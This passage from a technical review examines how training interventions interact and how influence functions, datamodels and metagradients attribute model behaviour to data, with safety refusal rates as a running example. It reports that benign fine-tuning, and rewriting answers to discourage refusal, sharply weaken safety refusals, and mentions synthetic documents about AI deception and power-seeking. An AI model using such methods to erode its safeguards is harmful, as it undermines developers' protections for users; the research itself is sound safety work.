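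### How much of alignment pretraining survives

*Alignment pretraining* means choosing pretraining data to influence how a model will behave as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues made the main comparison described in the previous section, and also varied when in training they used their synthetic documents about good or bad AI behaviour. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action after post-training, with no system prompt.

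| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Good behaviour | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Good behaviour | Last 9% of training | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Good behaviour | Last 1% | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Bad behaviour | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Bad behaviour | Last 9% | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Bad behaviour | Last 1% | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Documents about good behaviour, spread throughout pretraining, lowered the rate by 35.5 percentage points before post-training and by 21.7 points after it. About 61% of the benefit therefore remained, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to the wording used for the base models, 81% remained. These percentages are approximate because the evaluation prompts differed between the two stages.

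Post-training lowered the misalignment rate of the ordinary model by 9.8 points but raised that of the model trained on the good documents by 4.0 points. The second model's rate was already too low to fall by 9.8 points, but that does not explain why it rose. Tice and colleagues suggest that the post-training safety data was a poor match for the documents, because it mostly concerned misuse by people, while the documents concerned risks such as deception and power-seeking by AI systems. The rise almost disappeared with a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

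The direction of the effect of documents about bad behaviour may depend on when they are added. When they were spread throughout pretraining, the effect reversed, as described earlier, from +6.1 points before post-training to −8.0 after it. When they were added only in the last 9% of training, the effect was +22.5 points before post-training and still +9.7 after it. Timing was not the only difference, because the models that saw the documents throughout pretraining saw about ten times as many of them. Each recipe also had only one training run. Even so, an estimate made before post-training would have had the wrong sign for the first recipe and been more than twice the final effect for the second.

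### The same dataset on different models

We can treat an existing model as the combined result of all the steps that produced it. If the same fine-tuning data affects two models differently, the data must interact with something in their earlier training or design. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, using identical settings. They then measured how often the models answered the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark. The table gives these rates in per cent.

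| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 Alpaca examples | 10,000 Alpaca examples | 10,000 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.75 | 36.75 | 23.75 | 79.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.00 | 26.25 | 61.75 | 80.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.50 | 26.25 | 61.75 | |

With 10,000 Alpaca examples, the rate rose by 11 points in Llama 3 and by more than 50 points in the other two models. The paper describes the loss of safety in Llama 3 as not obvious. This understates the loss, since the model's rate on another benchmark, HarmBench, rose from 3.5% to 21.5%. The difference between the models is still large, and two of them are consecutive versions from the same developer.

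Dolly damaged Llama 3 about as badly as it damaged Llama 3.1, and with only 1,000 Alpaca examples, Llama 3 was the most damaged of the three models. Llama 3 is therefore not generally robust, and the interaction involves the model, the dataset and the amount of data. The table omits the Dolly result for Qwen2.5 because the published rates on all three benchmarks are identical to those for Llama 3 after one kind of filtering, which suggests a copying error.

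*DataShield* allows for this dependence when it scores individual training examples. It finds a direction in the model's activations that separates complying with a harmful request from refusing it. An example's score is how much further its answer lies along that direction than the model's own response would. The method approximates the position of the model's own response from the activation at the end of the prompt. The same example can therefore get different scores for different models. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the Alpaca examples lowered the rate from 61.75% to 26.75% in Qwen2.5, but only from 23.75% to 14.25% in Llama 3. A developer therefore cannot assume that such a filter will help one model as much as it helped another.

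### Order as a variable of its own

The four-recipe comparison includes one recipe that uses both interventions, but if they can run in either order, there are two such recipes. Each order has its own interaction contrast, and the two differ by y_AB − y_BA, where y_AB is the outcome when A comes first and y_BA is the outcome when B does. With five interventions, there are 32 possible recipes if order is ignored and 326 if the interventions can run in any order.

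If each step contributed a fixed amount regardless of what came before it, both orders would give the same outcome. So if the order changes the outcome, the steps' effects do not add. No strictly increasing change of scale can remove an order effect, because different outcomes stay different after the change. Effects can also be far from additive when order makes no difference, as may happen with two redundant safety measures.

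Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, proposed two measures for studying order. Let κ_AB and κ_BA be scores from 0 to 1 on a chosen test, such as the share of edited facts that the model gets right. Then

order-free error = 1 − max(κ_AB, κ_BA),

order sensitivity = |κ_AB − κ_BA|.

Order-free error shows how far the better order falls short of a perfect score, and order sensitivity shows how much is at stake in choosing the order. When a setting such as the degree of compression varies, the measures become areas: the area above the higher of the two curves and the area between them. (The printed formula for order-free error has a minimum instead of a maximum, but the paper's description and results use the maximum.)

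The researchers tested 417 compositions, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They combined knowledge editing, which changes particular facts; unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge; and compression, which sets some weights to zero (pruning) or stores weights less precisely (quantisation). Most of these methods modify a finished model and need far less compute than a training stage, which made so many comparisons feasible.

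The most extreme case combined the editing method LoRA with gradient ascent, an unlearning method that makes the unwanted text less probable. Order-free error for the success of the edits was 0.00 and order sensitivity was 1.0, so the edits succeeded completely in one order and failed completely in the other. Gradient ascent tends to destroy other knowledge too, which probably explains why the edits failed when it came last. With RMU, a more targeted unlearning method, the order sensitivity of edit success was at most 0.01 for all three editing methods.

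Compression often weakened the other interventions, and no single order was always best. Edits usually survived better when pruning came first, whereas unlearning generally worked better before compression. Editing worked better before one quantisation method but after another. General ability scores were a poor guide to these effects. For one pair of editing and pruning methods, order sensitivity was 0.00 on the knowledge test MMLU but 0.24 on edit success.

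Later work has found that order effects persist, but that some methods largely avoid them. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) notes that quantising a model after unlearning can weaken the unlearning more than it weakens the model's general usefulness. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), the order made a difference of only 0.3 points in a test run by the method's own developers. The model scored 25.4% on questions about hazardous knowledge when unlearning came before 8-bit quantisation, 25.1% when it came after, and 24.4% without quantisation.

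Order seems to matter more when interventions overlap. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers removed pairs of concepts from models one after the other. For closely related concepts, reversing the order changed the final weights by 0.81 to 1.00 times the size of an edit, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 for distant ones. In one case, the order in which they removed two Paris landmarks determined whether a third, uninvolved concept survived. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) explains a simpler case, in which each unit of the network is either pruned or quantised but not both. Order then matters only through the units that would switch treatments if it were reversed.

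### Why training steps need not commute

Two operations *commute* if they give the same result in either order. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, currently 4. Step A moves the weight halfway towards 0, and step B moves it halfway towards 10. Applying A and then B takes the weight to 2 and then 6, while applying B and then A takes it to 7 and then 3.5. The steps do not commute because how far each one moves the weight depends on where the weight starts.

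A real training step works in a similar way. Let θ be the model's weights, η the learning rate, and g_A(θ) the gradient of the loss on dataset A, which is the direction in weight space that increases this loss fastest. One step on A changes θ to θ − ηg_A(θ). A following step on B uses B's gradient at the new weights, which is approximately

g_B(θ − ηg_A) ≈ g_B − ηH_B g_A,

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. It describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. Subtracting the result of the reverse order gives

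θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

In the example with one weight, η = 0.5, both second derivatives are 1, and the gradients are 4 and −6. The formula gives 0.25 × (4 + 6) = 2.5, which is the difference between 6 and 3.5.

The order effect therefore shrinks with the square of the learning rate, just as interactions between small doses do. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) used the formula to predict which order of two datasets would give the lower loss on a third. With one step per dataset, its predictions were correct 98.1% of the time for supervised fine-tuning and 98.9% for DPO. With 20 steps per dataset, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the language-model experiments also updated only part of the final layer. The formula explains why order matters, but it would be a weak basis for predicting the effect of swapping whole training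 stages.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from, because it updates the model using the model's own generations. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the main distinction from supervised fine-tuning. Suppose that 1% of one model's attempts at a problem are correct, compared with 0.01% of another's. In 16 attempts, the first model has a 15% chance of producing at least one correct solution to reward, and the second has a 0.16% chance. The same prompts and reward function can therefore change the two models in very different ways.

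However, a better starting score does not guarantee a better result. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuned models with higher accuracy can end up weaker than others after identical reinforcement learning. In such cases, the fine-tuning change that raised accuracy has a crossing interaction with reinforcement learning, because it helps if training stops there but hurts if reinforcement learning follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) quotes a warning from Meta's Llama 4 report that too much supervised fine-tuning may constrain later reinforcement learning.

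*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) examines a possible reason. Models given too much supervised fine-tuning predicted the next token too confidently. During reinforcement learning, their gradients were larger than those of moderately trained models, but their weights changed less and their rewards improved less. Excessive confidence could contribute by making a model's attempts too similar, which leaves few differences for reinforcement learning to reinforce. To find out how much reinforcement learning contributes, a developer should therefore measure its gain from several fine-tuned starting points.

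### When to introduce safety data

Order can also matter within pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and harmful text with a special tag inserted. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text before then. They trained a fourth model on safe text throughout.

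With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning, which fits the earlier evidence that removing all examples of a harmful disposition can backfire. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, starting at about 20% worked best.

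The best time to start changed when the researchers generated text with SafeBeam, which produces several candidate continuations at once and discards those most likely to be followed by the tag for harmful text. Starting at 0% then gave the safest results at all three stages, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But with SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% were more resistant to an automated search for adversarial prompts. With ordinary generation, timing did not noticeably affect resistance to this attack.

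These results do not fully separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts on safety data later sees less of it. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone cannot explain the pattern, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. But a benefit from more data and a harm from starting too early could together produce the same peak in the middle. Placing the same number of safety tokens early, midway or late in training would separate the effects of timing and quantity. Several pretraining runs per schedule would also help, since the published error bars for ordinary generation appear to cover only random variation in the replies.

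### Weight changes that nearly add

The best evidence for additivity comes from *model merging*, which combines separately trained models without further training. Researchers fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks, then subtract the original weights from each copy to get a *task vector*, such as τ_A = θ_A − θ₀ for task A. Adding several task vectors to θ₀ gives a merged model, and the order in which they are added doesn't matter because addition commutes. In the example with one weight, A alone moves it from 4 to 2 and B alone moves it from 4 to 7, so the merged weight is 4 − 2 + 3 = 5. This lies between the two sequential results of 3.5 and 6.

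Merged models can keep nearly all of their separate skills, but interference can accumulate as the number of tasks grows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites 2023 results from Ilharco and colleagues in which models with two added task vectors retained 98.9% of the specialised models' performance. A model with all eight task vectors retained 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on the eight tasks together.

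*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives the condition under which merging works perfectly. For inputs x from task i, the merged model must behave as if only that task's vector were present:

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ),

where f is the model's output and each α sets the strength of a vector. On inputs that belong to none of the tasks, it must behave like the original model. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), an image model called CLIP came close to this condition only when its weights stayed near θ₀, which helps explain why merging works better after brief fine-tuning with a small learning rate. *Model Merging* (2026) attributes the interference to curvature, the same property that makes sequential steps fail to commute.

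Attribution needs a broader kind of additivity than this. Under the condition, a vector for mathematics does not affect translation, so only one vector contributes to each outcome. Safety fine-tuning, filtering and RLHF may all change the same outcome, such as the rate of harmful replies. Good performance on separate tasks does not show that such effects add up.

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) measured the departure from additivity directly in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after making the vectors equal in size. On programming prompts, the code and safety vectors interfered with each other about six points more than the code and mathematics vectors did. This difference did not appear on mathematics prompts. It also disappeared when the programming prompts used the fine-tuning format, so a developer who tested only in that format would have missed it.

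Merging also differs from training on several datasets at once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a positive interaction when a model was fine-tuned jointly on several domains, whereas merging separately trained changes tends to lose performance as their number grows. A developer can therefore use a merged model to make an additive forecast without much compute, but still has to train the combined recipe to measure how far the forecast is off.

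## Influence functions and the effect of groups of data

*Influence functions* use derivatives instead of retraining to estimate how a model would change if a training example had more or less weight. The technique comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017, according to *Under the Influence* (2026). To judge an intervention, a developer needs to know the effect of a group of examples, such as all the pages that a filter would remove. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for each example, which leaves out every interaction between the examples.

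### From one example to a group

Suppose a model trains on N examples and its weights θ minimise the average loss. Now give one example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ),

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Since z already has a weight of 1/N, setting ε = −1/N removes it. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive the effect of this change in two approximations.

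The first approximation gives the shift in the weights. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, and this stays true as ε changes. Differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + g = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Roughly, g measures how much the loss on z changes when the weights change slightly, and H measures how sharply the average loss curves. Extrapolating linearly from this slope to ε = −1/N gives a shift in the weights of (1/N)H⁻¹g.

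The second approximation converts the shift into a change in the outcome f. Multiplying by the gradient of f gives the influence score for removing z:

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹g.

For a group, the only difference is that g becomes the sum of the members' gradients. Both approximations are linear, one in ε and the other in θ, so the group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores. This additivity comes from the approximations, so it isn't evidence that the true effects add.

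A model with a single weight t shows what is lost. Let t = 1 and f = t², and suppose that removing either of two examples raises t by 1 and removing both raises it by 2.

| Examples removed | t | f | True change in f | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The slope of t² at t = 1 is 2, so each example scores 2 and the pair scores 4. The true joint effect is 8. The remaining 4 comes from the second-order term, which is half the second derivative of f times the square of the shift, or ½ × 2 × 2² = 4.

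Half of that gap of 4 is interaction, given by the interaction contrast 9 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 2. The other half arises because each score underestimates the effect of removing one example alone by 1. The gap between the summed scores and the true effect of a group is therefore not a measure of interaction, because the individual scores may be wrong too. This interaction is also removable, since the effects add exactly if the outcome is √f.

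### Why the order can be right when the sizes are wrong

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) reported the first large test of summed scores in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best set of weights. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most groups were deliberately made up of similar examples, which shared a feature, belonged to one cluster or all had high scores. They then retrained the model without each group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong, and usually too small.

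The underestimate arises because H describes the full dataset. When a group leaves, its contribution to the curvature leaves too, and the remaining examples hold the weights less firmly. Koh and colleagues corrected for this by recomputing the Hessian without the group, which brought the estimates close to the actual effects on most of their datasets. For a linear classifier and a group of k identical examples, the corrected estimate of the change in a prediction is

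(summed score) / (1 − kh),

where h is the share of the curvature that each copy supplies in the direction in which it pulls.

Suppose there are ten copies, each with a score of 1 and a share of 9%. Removing one copy changes the prediction by 1/0.91, or about 1.1, so its score is nearly right. Removing all ten changes the prediction by 10/0.1, or 100, which is ten times the sum of their scores, because the copies are redundant.

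If every group's score were too small by the same factor, the ranking would still be perfect, but it can fail when the factor varies. The ten copies have a summed score of 10 and an actual effect of about 100. Ten unrelated examples, each with a score of 2 and a negligible share of the curvature, have a summed score of 20 and an actual effect of about 20, so the scores rank the two groups in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the ranking broke down like this, and others in which predicted and actual effects had opposite signs. They could not fully explain why the scores predicted actual effects so much better on real datasets.

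As with small proxy models, influence scores can rank the effects of removing data perfectly and still miss every interaction between groups. Suppose the predicted effects of removing group A, group B and both are 1, 2 and 3, and the actual effects are 2, 5 and 9. The rankings are identical, but the actual contrast is 9 − 2 − 5 = 2 and the predicted contrast is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. Summed scores always predict a contrast of 0, so a high correlation between them and the results of retraining cannot show that two groups of data act independently.

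### Adding a pairwise term

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order estimate of the shift in the weights but add a second-order term for the outcome. Let sₐ = (1/N)H⁻¹gₐ be the estimated shift from removing example a, and let H_f be the matrix of second derivatives of f. Their estimate for a group is

Σₐ ∇fᵀsₐ + ½ Σₐ Σ_b sₐᵀH_f s_b.

The first sum is the ordinary group score. In the double sum, each pair of different examples appears twice, so sₐᵀH_f s_b estimates that pair's interaction contrast. In the example with t², this estimate is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, which equals the true contrast.

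When f is a loss, a positive pairwise term means that the two examples are redundant, so removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ. This makes sense because similar examples with different labels help locate the boundary between classes.

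They compared the estimate with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to the image classifier ResNet-9. The groups consisted of similar examples, whose combined effect is hard to predict by summing individual scores. The new estimate had the highest rank correlation in all six cases, improving on ordinary influence by as much as 0.67. Some of the gain may come from better scores for individual examples. But in a group of 100, the double sum has 9,900 terms for pairs of different examples and only 100 for single examples, so interactions probably matter more when the examples are alike.

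The pairwise term also made a large difference to data selection. Heo and colleagues chose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, selecting separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the best individual influence scores gave an average test score of 57.31, worse than the 63.00 from choosing at random. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score was 19.35% with this method and 46.75% with random selection. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.85, and scores were higher than with random selection on every task.

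Near-duplicates have similar scores, so selecting the highest-scoring examples tends to fill the training set with repeats. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, selecting by ordinary influence drew most of the examples from a few classes. The version with the pairwise term picks examples one at a time and penalises candidates that overlap with those already chosen.

The pairwise term detects only some interactions, because the estimated shifts in the weights still add. If the outcome is a linear function of the weights, H_f is zero and so is the predicted interaction, even though the ten copies described above interact strongly for such an outcome. So an estimated contrast near zero is weak evidence that effects add. Basu and colleagues had earlier added a second-order correction to the weight shift itself, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable when they tested it.

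*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores a group of data directly, by measuring how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when the group is withheld. This avoids counting duplicates twice, but the score has no sign, so it cannot distinguish data that made a model safer from data that made it more dangerous.

### What changes for language models

The derivation requires the inverse of H, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate the inverse. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes the usual replacements for H, which include a more stable matrix called the Gauss–Newton Hessian and compressed versions called K-FAC and EK-FAC. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that these compressed versions treat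 weights in different layers as uncorrelated. With such approximations, Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

The derivation also requires the gradient to be zero at the final weights, but developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum. H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The standard fix is to add a constant to H's diagonal. According to *Under the Influence*, this changes the estimated quantity from the leave-one-out effect to something closer to the effect of adjusting the existing model with the example reweighted, while keeping the model's weights and predictions near their current values.

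Influence functions are also harder to apply when a model is trained in several stages. The loss minimised in fine-tuning does not include pretraining documents, so the formula for that stage gives them no score. A developer can instead compute a document's influence on the base model, but later training may change the effect or even reverse its sign, as happened with some of the documents about misbehaving AI in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

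Evidence from retraining is mixed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how a 67-million-parameter model learns grammar, and checked the method by training 270 models with different groups of data removed. It cautions that influence scores do not predict the size of the effect of retraining, and may miss redundancy when only removing a whole group has a measurable effect.

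In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on fine-tuning data for four language models. They mainly studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, then repeated the test for safety refusals on OLMo2-7B. A refusal rate has no useful derivative, so they scored examples by their effect on the average log-probability of sample refusals. They selected the 2.5% of examples that should most promote refusal and the 2.5% that should most weaken it.

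Deleting either of these two groups gave OLMo2-7B a score of 0.825 on HarmBench, where higher is safer, although the two deletions should have had opposite effects. The original recipe scored 0.841, and deleting random examples gave 0.806. Doubling the weight of the selected examples was no more reliable than deleting them. But keeping the prompts of the refusal-promoting group and replacing the answers with ones that discouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.416. The same change to random examples lowered it only to 0.631.

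The scores therefore identified examples where changing the answer had an unusually large effect, but they did not predict the effect of deleting those examples. This may be because the other 97.5% of the data produces much the same behaviour, or because of errors in the approximations. In either case, showing that changing an example is an effective way to insert a new behaviour does not show that the original example caused the old one.

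### Following the training run

Some methods avoid assuming that training reached a minimum by tracing each example's effect through the training steps that followed it. If an example changes the weights at one step, the next step multiplies that change by approximately (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. Multiplying the change by the factor for each remaining step in turn approximates the example's effect on the final weights.

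This formula applies to plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates and carries momentum from one step to the next. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* At the lowest learning rates they tried, it raised the rank correlation between predictions and retraining results from 0.480 to 0.842 for GPT-2 and from 0.330 to 0.665 for Llama 3.2-1B. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the Llama correlation was only 0.276. Accuracy also fell as the number of remaining training steps grew, which suggests the method would be less reliable for attributing a finished model's behaviour to early pretraining.

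*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the outcome with respect to every example's weight. Its algorithm works backwards from the final model. At each step it reloads the saved model weights and batch of data, calculates how the examples in that batch affected the outcome, and carries the derivative back to the previous step. A derivative taken through the entire training procedure in this way is called a *metagradient*.

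The predictions were tested by removing random subsets containing 1% of the data and retraining with the same initial weights and data order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma-2B. Because the initial weights and data order are fixed, the predictions apply to one particular model, which suits an auditor. A developer planning a new training recipe would need to average over several seeds.

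MAGIC shows that much of the earlier failure came from poor estimates of the derivative, but it does not show that effects add. Its accuracy declined when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. They attribute the decline to curvature, since even an exact derivative gives a straight-line prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one metagradient gives predictions for every subset at once. Like the predictions of the linear datamodels in the next section, these are sums, so they always imply an interaction contrast of 0.

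The subsets were also random, and a random 1% rarely contains all the examples that teach one thing. A data filter removes related examples, where redundancy is more likely to matter. A better test of MAGIC for data filtering would remove whole sources or topics of different sizes and compare the predicted and actual changes.

Two practical problems limit its use on a full recipe. Each test question needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. A simple remedy is to start from the model after a few hundred steps, but data used before then get no score. In the Gemma experiment, the method started from the pretrained model, so it attributed nothing to pretraining data.

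### When an update changes the later data

The methods above keep all the other training data fixed. In reinforcement learning, removing one update changes the model, which then generates different answers to learn from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) therefore distinguishes the effect of removing an update when later training uses the recorded data (*replay*) from the effect when the changed model collects new data (*recollection*).

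For example, suppose an early update rewards a mediocre answer of an unusual kind. Removing that update might slightly improve the final model if the later data stay fixed, but make it worse if the data are generated anew, because the model would then produce that kind of answer too rarely to find good versions of it. Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even with only two rounds of learning.

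For a small change in an update's weight, the relationship is

recollection effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in probability of later data) × (outcome with those data),

where the sum covers every possible sequence of later data. Replay leaves out the second term. Rege proves that records from one run cannot supply it in general, even with the results of replaying every possible sequence, because they do not show how the data would respond to a different model.

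The records can be enough when the model affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. RLHF with fixed prompts and a fixed reward model roughly meets these conditions. A developer could in principle reweight the recorded answers by how much more or less likely the altered model would be to give them. This would fail if the altered model gave answers that the original never could, or if developers wrote new prompts in response to the model's behaviour in unknown ways. Replay is also a good approximation when the learning rate is small and no choice is close to certain, because its error then shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

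In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated both terms for simulated robots that learn to move. They removed subsets of the training data and retrained for two rounds, letting the altered model collect new data in the second. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.192 for one robot and 0.218 for the other. The correlations were almost the same, at 0.191 and 0.218, when the predictions left out the effect on later data.

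This is weak evidence that the effect on later data is small, because the experiment allowed only one round of new data and correlations of about 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues caution that the effect may not always be small. They also found examples in a simulated lunar landing that looked harmful over a short period but helped in the long run.

Even such rough scores can help researchers choose data. In an RLHF-style test, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text, and used the scores to discard samples that seemed harmful to training. On average, the model reached a given level of toxicity more than three times faster than with standard training.

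### Scores for a whole intervention such as RLHF

Removing RLHF from a recipe removes more than a list of examples, because RLHF includes human comparisons, a reward model, prompts, generated answers and thousands of updates. Summing the influence scores of the comparisons estimates the effect of giving them slightly less weight when fitting the reward model. The sum does not describe a recipe without any comparisons, because that recipe would have no reward model.

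A developer could instead define a dose a that scales all the RLHF updates, from 0 (none) to 1 (the full amount), and compute the derivative at a = 1 to find the effect of slightly less RLHF. Suppose the harmful-reply rate is 40e^(−3a) per cent, which falls from 40% without RLHF to about 2% with the full dose. The slope at the full dose is about −6, so a first-order estimate predicts that removing RLHF would raise the rate by 6 percentage points. The true rise is 38 points. The derivative is correct at the full dose, but the curve is much steeper at lower doses, where most of the reduction occurs.

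Influence scores are better suited to questions about the data within an intervention. They can suggest which comparisons or prompts to inspect, and predict whether a small change in their weight would raise or lower the outcome. They can also help developers look for the source of an unwanted behaviour, which a later section covers. Before relying on the scores, a developer should remove a few coherent groups of data, retrain, and check the predicted signs and sizes of the effects as well as their ranking. For RLHF, the retrained model should generate its own new answers, because reusing the old ones tests a different effect.

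Influence scores from a single finished model cannot show whether RLHF is redundant with safety fine-tuning, because ordinary influence assigns no interaction to any pair. The developer could compute the derivative with respect to the RLHF dose in two models, one with safety fine-tuning and one without. A difference between the two derivatives would indicate an interaction near the full dose of RLHF. Measuring the interaction between the complete interventions would still require all four recipes, two of which these models already supply.

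## Datamodels and how much of a behaviour a sum can predict

Influence functions extrapolate from a single trained model. A *datamodel* instead uses the results of many training runs on different parts of the data, and predicts the outcome from which parts a run included. The simplest kind is a sum with one term for each part. A sum that predicts well does not by itself show that the parts act separately, because how well it fits also depends on how often the runs included each part, which the researcher chooses.

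### Learning from thousands of training runs

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the method. They draw a random subset of the training data, train a model on it from scratch, and record an outcome for one test input. After many repetitions, they regress the outcomes on which examples each subset contained. Let zⱼ be 1 if a run included source j and 0 if it did not. A linear datamodel is then

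v̂(z) = θ₀ + Σ θⱼzⱼ,

where θⱼ is the fixed amount that source j contributes. A source can be a single example or a whole dataset. Each test input needs its own coefficients, but the same trained models can supply the outcomes for all of them.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the images, at 17 seconds per network. The outcome was the *margin*, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The regression included a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, because most training images have little effect on the margin for any one test image. Without the penalty, a datamodel fitted to all 300,000 networks predicted worse than a penalised one fitted to 10,000.

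On new random halves, predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. The figure is this high partly because it pools 10,000 test images, some much easier than others, so a datamodel that predicted only each image's average margin would also score well. Averaging the actual margins over 100 networks trained on the same subset also raised it, by removing most of the random variation between runs. Still, the individual images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted showed a strong linear relationship.

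Predicting the effect of removing chosen images from the full dataset is a harder test, because the resulting subsets look nothing like random halves. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, choosing them in five ways, such as taking those most similar to the test image. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images. For 300 test images, they also searched for a small set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify the test image. When they retrained without these sets, more than 90% of the predicted misclassifications occurred. About half of the sets had at most 250 images.

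These results are good evidence that sums can be useful for image classifiers, even when the removed images resemble each other. But they only cover removals of up to 2.6% of the data, and a data filter or a training stage can be a much larger change. They also don't show how much of the outcome comes from interactions. To work that out, we need to write out what a sum omits.

### The terms a sum leaves out

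With d sources there are 2ᵈ possible subsets. The following polynomial can match any set of outcomes for them exactly:

v(z) = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + … + c₁₂…d z₁z₂…z_d.

The sums run over single sources, pairs, triples and so on. There are no squared terms, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. The coefficient cᵢ is the effect of adding source i to a model that has none of the sources, and cᵢⱼ is the interaction contrast for i and j when all the others are absent. Mathematicians call this a *multilinear expansion*. With ten sources, it has one constant, ten first-order terms, 45 pairwise terms and 968 higher-order terms. A full factorial design, described earlier, measures all of them.

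A linear datamodel has only a constant and first-order terms, but its coefficients do not simply equal the cᵢ. The regression also absorbs whatever part of the higher-order terms a sum can imitate. Suppose that each run includes each source independently with probability p, the *inclusion rate*. The product of two sources can be rewritten as

z₁z₂ = −p² + pz₁ + pz₂ + (z₁ − p)(z₂ − p).

The last term averages zero and has no correlation with z₁ or z₂, so no sum can predict any of it. The terms before it are linear, so if the outcome is z₁z₂, the regression gives each source a coefficient of p, even though neither source has any effect alone.

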